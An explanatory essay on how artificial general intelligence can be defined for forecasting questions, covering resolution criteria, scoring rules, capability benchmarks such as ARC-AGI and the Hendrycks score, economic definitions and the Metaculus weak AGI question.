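# Defining artificial general intelligence for forecasting: capability tests, public consensus and how questions resolve

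## What a forecasting question needs, and why "AGI" does not supply it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do more or less the whole range of intellectual work that people do, unlike a chess program, which does one job. Several AI companies have made building it their stated aim, and for years researchers in surveys, traders in markets and hobbyists on forecasting websites have predicted when it will arrive. We can check these predictions only if we can tell whether the predicted event has happened. This is easy for an election or an eclipse but hard for AGI, first of all because the term itself is unclear.

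### From writing to resolution

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a stated deadline or date range and stated rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding the answer. The resolver is the person, committee, company or voting system that applies these criteria.

On Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from thousands of people, moderators edit each draft question before it opens. Forecasters then enter probabilities, which they can revise until the question closes. An administrator later resolves it as yes or no if the question was whether something would happen, or as a date if the question was when. Metaculus likens the resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters who take part agree to be scored by the criteria, which override the background notes if the two conflict.

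A forecasting question needs someone with the authority to make the final decision on how it resolves. Metaculus makes that decision itself, though for the questions it considers most important it appoints a Resolution Council, a named person or group, to decide. Good Judgment Open, a crowd-forecasting site, also reserves the final decision for itself. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, staff rely on credible press reports from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC unless a question names another source.

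Minor details such as the time zone can decide how a question resolves. If a question gives no time zone, Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time and Good Judgment Open uses Pacific Time. A system that qualified at 2 a.m. in London on 1 January would therefore miss a "before 1 January" deadline on Metaculus but meet it on Good Judgment Open. Good Judgment Open also dates an event to the day it happened, regardless of when the press reported it. That rule works for a missile test, but it is less clear how it would work for AGI, because observers might need months to find out what a system can do.

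### Scores, prices and annulled questions

Once the resolver has ruled, the site can score the forecasts. Good Judgment Open does so with a formula that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event and it happens. The score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If the resolver had ruled that the event did not happen, the same forecast would have scored 0.98, so an unreliable ruling makes the score unreliable too.

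The formula appealed to Brier because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and states f expects a score of 2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²], which is lowest when f equals p. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 20% every time scores 0.44, and saying "no rain" every time scores 0.60. But AGI will arrive at most once, and it takes many resolved questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

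In a prediction market, the forecast is a price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, and trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks it is 20% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read 30 cents as a probability of 30%. This reading is approximate, because fees and thin trading distort the price and few people want to lock up money for ten years to earn a few cents.

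The contract pays on the resolver's ruling, so traders are strictly pricing the chance that the resolver will say yes, which can differ from the chance that the event happens. This difference hardly matters for a football match, but it can matter a good deal for other events. In the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant describes a debt market on the exchange Kalshi in which many traders lost real money, and concludes that it is very hard to write clear criteria that also match the headline question.

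Sometimes the resolver cannot apply the rules and annuls the question, closing it without an answer. Since April 2023, Metaculus has labeled such questions "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts and "Annulled" when the facts are known but the question is unclear. Forecasters receive no score in either case, even after months of work.

The possibility of annulment also changes the forecasts people enter. If a forecaster sees a 40% chance of yes, a 40% chance of no and a 20% chance of annulment, the best number to enter is 50%, because annulled questions are not scored. A newspaper that reports this as a 50% chance of yes is wrong, since the forecaster puts that chance at 40%.

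### The test of a good question

A forecasting question is good if two fair resolvers with the same facts would reach the same answer. Metaculus describes it as a question where the community can agree, before and after the event, whether the outcome satisfies the terms. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as a bad example, and prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050.

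Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also include a thought experiment from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether its criteria came true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is hard to answer even for a clairvoyant, because it doesn't specify what counts as a goal or as supplying one, and no further fact about the future would settle that. "Will AGI exist by 2030?" fails in the same way without further criteria.

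Resolution criteria can also be too narrow. Good Judgment Open leaves some questions loose on purpose, because a large event can happen in many ways and a question about only one of them may miss it. Metaculus instead suggests asking several narrow questions on the same theme. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the harm an unclear case does depends on how probable the case is, and warns that it grows with the time horizon. Questions about AGI often run for decades, so a newspaper whose reporting is meant to settle one may close before the question resolves.

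### Trading a word for a procedure

A question writer wants an operational definition, which specifies the observation or procedure that decides whether a term applies. The name comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". His favourite example was length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. In Bridgman's view, these are strictly two concepts, which share a name because the two methods agree wherever both apply.

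Philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard this view as too extreme for a theory of meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports. A forecasting question needs much less than that, only a procedure that everybody accepts for the purposes of the question. But Bridgman's warning still applies, because two tests for AGI are two different targets, and nobody has shown that their results agree in the way that length measurements by ruler and by light beam do.

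The most famous operational definition in AI comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which predates the field's name. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" and considered settling it by the ordinary use of the words, but he dismissed this as absurd because it would make the answer a matter for a Gallup poll. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

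Turing then used the new terms to forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The forecast has a date, a threshold and a procedure, which are most of what a modern forecasting question needs. It does not say who would resolve it, and two resolvers might disagree about who counts as an average interrogator. They would have far more to disagree about if he had forecast that machines would think by 2000.

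Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, and admitted that "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution". Someone can accept every result of the game and still deny that it has anything to do with thinking.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud (1997) used "AGI" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. The term meant systems that were at least as complex and fast as a human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. This definition was precise enough for a warning about the balance of power, but it was not written with measurement in mind.

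The term became popular by another route. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that he thought this title too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. He also acknowledges that the name is flawed, because no real system is ever totally general and, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

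The term caught on anyway. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers felt projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had narrowed their field, and they wanted a way to point back to the original goal. A name can do that without anyone deciding what would count as reaching the goal. Goertzel's own early definition, which the essay *agi (disambiguation)* reproduces, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", among other things, and two fair resolvers could disagree about what counts as "reasonable".

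### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestedness

People often complain that AGI is "ill-defined", which runs together three troubles that need different treatment.

"AGI" is ambiguous because it has several meanings. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists some of them. OpenAI's charter uses the term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while another definition requires $100 billion in profits. "This company has built AGI" could therefore be true under one definition and false under the other. A question writer can easily fix this by choosing one meaning and stating it in the resolution criteria. Otherwise, the meaning may also change before the question resolves. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the term as "a constantly moving goalpost", because people revise what they require as AI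 systems master more tasks. In a twenty-year question, the forecasters at the start and the resolver at the end may mean different things by "AGI".

A term is vague if it has no sharp boundary, and choosing one meaning for it does not remove the vagueness. A man who is losing his hair eventually goes bald, but no single hair makes the difference. Likewise, if AGI is a system that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks, no single task marks the point at which a system becomes AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI, but Scientific American pointed out that their paper did not specify how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that two people would probably not agree on the month of AGI's arrival, or even the year. A cutoff solves this problem, though it will be somewhat arbitrary, as a voting age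 is.

Contestedness is harder to deal with. Suppose a system can do all of a lawyer's desk work but cannot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Two people who know exactly what it can do and understand each other perfectly may still disagree about whether it is AGI, because only one of them thinks physical skill is part of what matters about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. On their account, people have not agreed on a definition of AGI because their values conflict.

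That is probably not true of every dispute. Some arguments about AGI would stop if the parties said which definition they were using. But neither choosing a meaning nor drawing a line would end the argument about the coffee. The writer can stipulate that kitchens do not count, and the question will then resolve cleanly. People who think kitchens do count will reply, with some justification, that the question was not about AGI.

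### Two families of criteria

Question writers have dealt with this in two main ways. A capability criterion is met when a system performs stated tasks at a stated level, as in Turing's game and the best-known Metaculus questions on AGI. A recognition criterion is met when a stated group, such as experts, journalists, the public or a company, says that AGI exists. If one party's announcement is enough, usually the developer's, it is a declaration criterion. Turing made both a capability forecast and a recognition forecast. Right after his forecast about five minutes of questioning, he predicted that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. This is close to the poll he had dismissed a few pages earlier. Writers who use a capability criterion define AGI in advance and may define it wrongly,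 while those who use a recognition criterion leave the definition to people at the time, who disagree about it.

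## Definitions of AGI by what a system can do

A capability criterion for AGI needs a unit of measurement and a threshold. It also needs to specify which people the system must match, at which tasks, and with what help. Many definitions leave these choices unstated. Most of the well-known ones measure one of four things: how well a system performs across many tasks, how it scores on the cognitive tests that psychologists give people, how efficiently it learns something new, or how much paid work it could do.

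### Performance and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compared nine earlier definitions and used them to develop a grid called "Levels of AGI". The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of mental tasks and can learn new skills. The rows are levels of performance. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 as Emerging AGI, and thought that Competent AGI was the level closest to most earlier definitions.

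"Levels of AGI" defines AGI only by what a system can do, so a system need not be conscious or think as people do. It also does not need physical skills, and it can qualify before anyone puts it to work. For example, a program that diagnoses as well as doctors would still have that ability if the law forbade hospitals to use it.

"Skilled adults" are a demanding comparison group. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. If the same rule applies to law and radiology, a Competent AGI must match the median lawyer at law and the median radiologist at reading scans, which no single person can do.

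Morris and colleagues say they did not settle which tasks make up the range, whether any are compulsory, or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. For a self-driving car, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. If the same rule applied to every task, the standard for AGI would rise whenever people got better AI assistants.

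Morris and colleagues proposed a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list every task that a general system could do. A tester can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Adding tasks over time is sensible for research, because developers cannot train a system for a test that nobody has written yet, but it is awkward for a forecasting question, whose resolution criteria should not change after forecasters have entered their probabilities.

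The grid also has only two columns for generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead. Five levels describe real systems better than two, but a question writer would still have to say which level counts as AGI.

A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), replaced the open-ended range of tasks with ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to a system and to a large sample of people, then report what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty.

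The sample would represent adults who have finished upper secondary school, a much weaker comparison group than "skilled adults". Most of these adults cannot write a computer program, so a system could beat the median adult at programming and still be worse than the median programmer. A system could therefore be "better than the median human" by the 2026 standard but not by the 2023 one, although three researchers worked on both.

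Burnell and colleagues argue for testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this makes some results harder to interpret. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They say the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

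They set no threshold at which a system becomes AGI. A system that fell short on any one faculty would clearly lack human generality, but even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny. They profiled three hypothetical systems but scored no real ones. They consider existing tests inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Mental tests made for people

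Hendrycks and colleagues scored real systems. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which test results rise and fall together. If people who are good at remembering digits also tend to be good at remembering words, the method groups both under one ability.

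The result is ten domains worth 10% each. A system's AGI score is the sum, and 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
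| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
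| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities, many with their own pass marks. A model can earn the two points for algebra by scoring above 90% on the algebra part of MATH, a well-known set of problems, if checks show that it has not memorised the answers. For inductive reasoning, the team used two private sets of Raven's matrices, which are puzzles solved by finding the missing piece of a pattern. A model gets no marks below the human median, half marks from the median and full marks from the 90th percentile.

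GPT-5's scores were very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none in storing long-term memories, so it could solve competition problems but could not recall the name of someone the user had introduced the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers hide such gaps with workarounds, such as giving a model a very long record of past work in place of a memory, or letting it search for facts it cannot reliably recall. Their tests therefore exclude external tools for common sense and arithmetic but allow search for current affairs.

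Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind about whether a system's notes count as memory. If an assistant recalls a client's name by looking it up in its own notes, Burnell and colleagues could treat the notes as part of the system and give it credit. Hendrycks and colleagues would be reluctant to do so, because they don't think looking things up can replace a memory that learns from experience. They have some reason to worry, since long records take a lot of computation to process and fail on jobs that build up weeks of context. But if the notes worked well enough, an employer would probably have little reason to care about the difference.

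Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tests, but this may not hold for AI, so they gave no domain priority. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. Multiplying the ten domain scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 zero, because it scored zero in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by amnesia. The weights don't matter at 100%, which requires full marks in every domain, but they can change how a forecasting question about reaching 80% resolves.

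A different problem with the 100% threshold is that it is stricter than the definition. Full marks require proficiency in multivariate calculus and a score in the top tenth of people on Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not someone with a college degree, so many well-educated adults would fall short.

There is also no official grader. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and expect people to grade systems themselves, and they accept that people's scores may differ. That is reasonable for finding a model's weak points. But a system needs every point to reach 100%, so a dispute about one ability could decide whether it counts as AGI. For example, one of the abilities is speaking in a voice that sounds natural and not robotic, and two fair resolvers could easily disagree about whether a system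 does that.

A test that works for people may measure something different in a machine. People who can repeat a long string of digits usually have good working memory in general, but nobody has established that the same is true of language models.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released much stronger models.

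### Learning something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can make a system good at a known task by training it on enough examples, so a high score may reflect preparation more than intelligence. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself will beat a child who learned the rules last week, but the child learned far more from each game.

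Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run tests based on this idea. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, "as efficiently as a human can". The first two versions of its test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it.

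The foundation often points out that people can solve all the puzzles. This is true of people as a group, but it does not show that a typical person could solve every puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tested the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved them all. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

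For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also measured how efficiently people learn, in a study of 458 participants described in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions taken by players who completed that level. It excludes players who gave up, so it describes only people who succeeded at the level.

In about six months, AI systems went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to saturating it, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the leading models scored under 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

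GPT-6.2 Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's testing policy describes two. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted harness and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

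A forecasting question that asked only whether a model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 could therefore resolve either way for this model. The ranking of models also depends on the harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026), which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 is behind Astra on the results page, where it scored 97.7%.

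OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed history, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, saw "a potential parity issue" if developers use different settings, but found it acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost clearly.

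There are arguments for both harnesses. People keep their train of thought between moves, while a model on the standard harness loses more or less everything except its notes. But using the same harness for every developer makes comparisons fairer, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. If ARC Prize is right, the 70.3% is the better guide to how far GPT-6.2 Astra is from AGI.

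The amount of reasoning a tester allows also affects the score, and the size of the effect depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness at its "low" setting and 62.7% at "max". On the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off.

Whether a system performs "as efficiently as a human" also depends on how efficiency is measured. ARC Prize counts actions, and by that measure GPT-6 Astra with the adapted harness beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. But it cost much more than the human players did. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800, which is about $139 per game even if the run covered all 135 games in the series. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Judging efficiency by cost, one could say that the model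 has not yet matched people.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as AGI. It said at the launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself.

This is consistent, but it means that the test can provide evidence against AGI but cannot show that AGI has been achieved. In its report on the human study, in April 2026, the foundation wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The fact that people could learn the games and AI could not was good evidence against AGI, but when that gap closed, the foundation declined to conclude that AGI had been achieved. A question writer who uses ARC-AGI-3 as a threshold must therefore be willing to count as AGI something that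 the test's makers do not.

### Doing people's jobs

The economic definitions are based on what AI could do in the labour market. The most influential, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is attractive because work is a large part of why people care about AGI, and because economists already measure work.

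"Most" in OpenAI's charter could mean most occupations or most work by value. If AI outperforms people at six of an economy's ten occupations, but those six account for only 40% of all wages, it meets the first reading but not the second. The charter also does not specify whether "outperform" refers to quality, speed or cost, whether the humans are average workers or the best in the field, or whether physical work counts. The phrase "economically valuable work" seems to include plumbing, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company shut down its robotics division in 2021. They place the charter's threshold at about the Exceptional level, two levels above Competent AGI, which matches most other definitions.

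Economically valuable work will also change over time. As machines take over some work, its price may fall and people may move to jobs that don't exist today, so AI could keep automating work for a long time without being able to do "most economically valuable work". Some forecasters avoid this problem by fixing a base year. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes a common threshold of this kind, which is met when AI could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

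Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter concept, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast for HLMI in the survey that Aguilera Briones cites is 2047. Requiring "every" task makes HLMI much harder to reach than the charter's "most", since a single task at which people remain better rules it out. HLMI also depends on prices. A system that does every task better than people but costs ten times as much is not HLMI, but it would become HLMI if the price of computing fell far enough, even if its abilities stayed the same.

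A narrower idea is the drop-in remote worker, an AI system that could take over a remote employee's job without the job being redesigned. It excludes physical work and applies to a whole job instead of a task. The difference matters because a system might write every report that an accountant writes and still fail as an accountant, because it does not notice that a client has stopped answering emails. Redesign is ruled out because a company can often automate much of a job by reorganising the work around the machine, which does not show that the machine could replace the employee. The phrase does not specify which remote job the system has to do or for how long, so the test could be anything from a week of customer support to a year of managing a software team.

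Anyone who uses an economic definition of AGI has to choose between what AI could do and what it actually does. Actual use is easier to observe, but it depends on laws, customs and caution as well as ability, so Morris and colleagues exclude it from their definition. What AI could do is closer to what people mean by AGI, but Aguilera Briones points out that this is hard to establish without deployment. For example, a bank may have to give an AI system its loan officers' work to find out whether the system can replace them.

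Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of AGI, noting that the iPhone generates billions of dollars but is not generally intelligent. This is a good argument against defining AGI by profit, but a weaker one against the definition in OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most work. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people. On their account, AGI could arrive well before Replacement AI.

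### One claim, different verdicts

Aguilera Briones applies definitions from all four families to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Many people made some version of this claim between 2023 and 2025. The comparison splits the performance family into definitions that require only better results than people on some set of tasks, and the DeepMind grid.

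| Definition | Evidence used | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Better results than people on a set of tasks | Whatever tasks the claimant chooses | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough and the results hold up |
| Levels of AGI | Chatbots of 2023, rated "Emerging" | No |
| Mental tests made for people | The uneven scores that Hendrycks and colleagues reported | No |
| Skill acquisition | 24% for the best 2025 competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 | No |
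| Economic | No evidence of broad replacement of workers | Undetermined |

Aguilera Briones also considers people who think no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable and would refuse to answer yes or no.

The claim depends heavily on how one reads "well-educated adult". Someone who counts tasks would say that AI beats such an adult if it wins on many of them, and the person making the claim can choose tasks that AI does well. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match the adult across all ten domains, which a system with no long-term memory does not do. Aguilera Briones argues that the claim is persuasive because it has the prestige of the stricter standard, even though the AI meets only the looser one.

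A defender of the claim could reply that the demanding standards are too strict, because it seems perverse to insist that a system that can handle most of an educated adult's paid work also solve strange puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, a choice that more test results would not settle.

The comparison is only an illustration. A single author selected the definitions, worded the claim and did all the scoring, and nobody else has yet repeated the scoring. Aguilera Briones dates the sources of the evidence to 2024 and 2025, and the verdicts rest on different systems. DeepMind rated the ChatGPT of 2023, while the psychometric scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 24% score is from a competition entry that cost 20 cents per puzzle, and the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified at the time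 scored 37.6%. The table therefore does not show that one system passes one test and fails another, but the argument about definitions does not depend on that.

The ARC-AGI evidence is the most outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best competition entry scored 24% a year earlier. If Aguilera Briones repeated the exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra alone, the "no" for skill acquisition would be hard to defend on the old grounds. Most of the other verdicts would require further work from whoever applies the definitions. To place the model on the DeepMind grid, they would first have to choose the tasks and the pass mark. To apply the Hendrycks definition, they would have to grade the model on all ten domains and decide whether its notes count as memory. To apply the charter's definition, they would have to agree on how to count work and then find out how much of it the model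 can do. ARC-AGI-3 already provides two scores, but ARC Prize does not accept either as proof of AGI.

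## The Metaculus AGI questions: a list of tests as the target

Question writers who cannot settle on one definition of AGI can list several tests and require a single system to pass them all. The two best-known AGI forecasts, both on Metaculus, use conjunctive criteria of this kind. One is about "weakly general AI" and the other about "general AI", so they are often called the weak and the strong question. By October 2026, according to Metaculus, about 1,800 people had forecast on the weak question and about 1,900 on the strong one.

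### The weak question

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020. An early version used the same four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence", so the label has become more modest while the tests have stayed put. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the rules. A system must be able to

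- reliably fool the judges in a Turing test "of the type" that could earn the silver medal of the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

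The question's author describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. That understates the difficulty of the SAT requirement, which calls for a 75th-percentile score that about three quarters of the students who take the exam don't reach.

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges chatted with a program and a person and tried to tell them apart. Its founder offered $25,000 for the first program that judges could not distinguish from a person, but nobody won it. The last contest took place in September 2019, with no human competitors, so the prize had ended or was close to ending when the weak question opened. The criterion is still usable because the words "of the type" allow a similar test to stand in for the prize, but somebody has to decide what is similar enough. Metaculus' administrators have said they would expect an adversarial test with reasonably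 well-informed judges.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened in September 2021, after the contest had ended. Five people entered forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous about a month after it opened. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters. By December 2024, it had closed at 60% but had not been resolved.

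Some evidence suggests that a system could now pass. A trader on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, pointed to a 2025 experiment in which participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time, after researchers prompted it to act human. Those conversations lasted five minutes, whereas Loebner judges had 25 minutes from 2010 on, so a strict resolver could reject the experiment as evidence.

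The Winograd test is more usable. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Early programs struggled with such sentences because grammar alone does not show what "it" refers to. The suggested dataset, Winogrande, contains thousands of these sentences and is still available, though developers now have little reason to report scores on it.

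Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought in February 2026 that systems had met three of the four criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The credit to GPT-3 looks premature, since OpenAI reported only 87.5% on Winogrande for GPT-4, a later model. Current models would probably clear the 90% threshold if someone ran the test.

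The SAT criterion's required score is easier to meet than its limit of ten SAT exams in the training data. OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 in mathematics for GPT-4, and the 75th percentile was 600 in 2016. The exam has since moved to computers, but the rules specify papers from about 2015 to 2020, which still exist. Old papers are easy to find online, so a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten, which would disqualify it even with a perfect score. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check.

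The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player has to climb ladders, avoid skulls and fetch keys in the right order before scoring many points. A program that learns by trial and error therefore gets little feedback. Anthony (2017) had already asked Metaculus forecasters *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* When forecasting closed in August 2018, their estimate was June 2019. The question was still unresolved in November 2025.

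whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an informal attempt to get around the problem. Operator was an early OpenAI agent that used a computer by looking at the screen, and it saw the screen badly. The tester therefore built a simpler platform game that it could see. Operator got stuck on a ladder several times and won only after the tester explained that it was climbing even when it could not see itself move. The tester thought the real game's visuals and controls were far beyond Operator, but considered the criterion satisfied "per its original intention" anyway. A resolver who followed the wording could hardly agree.

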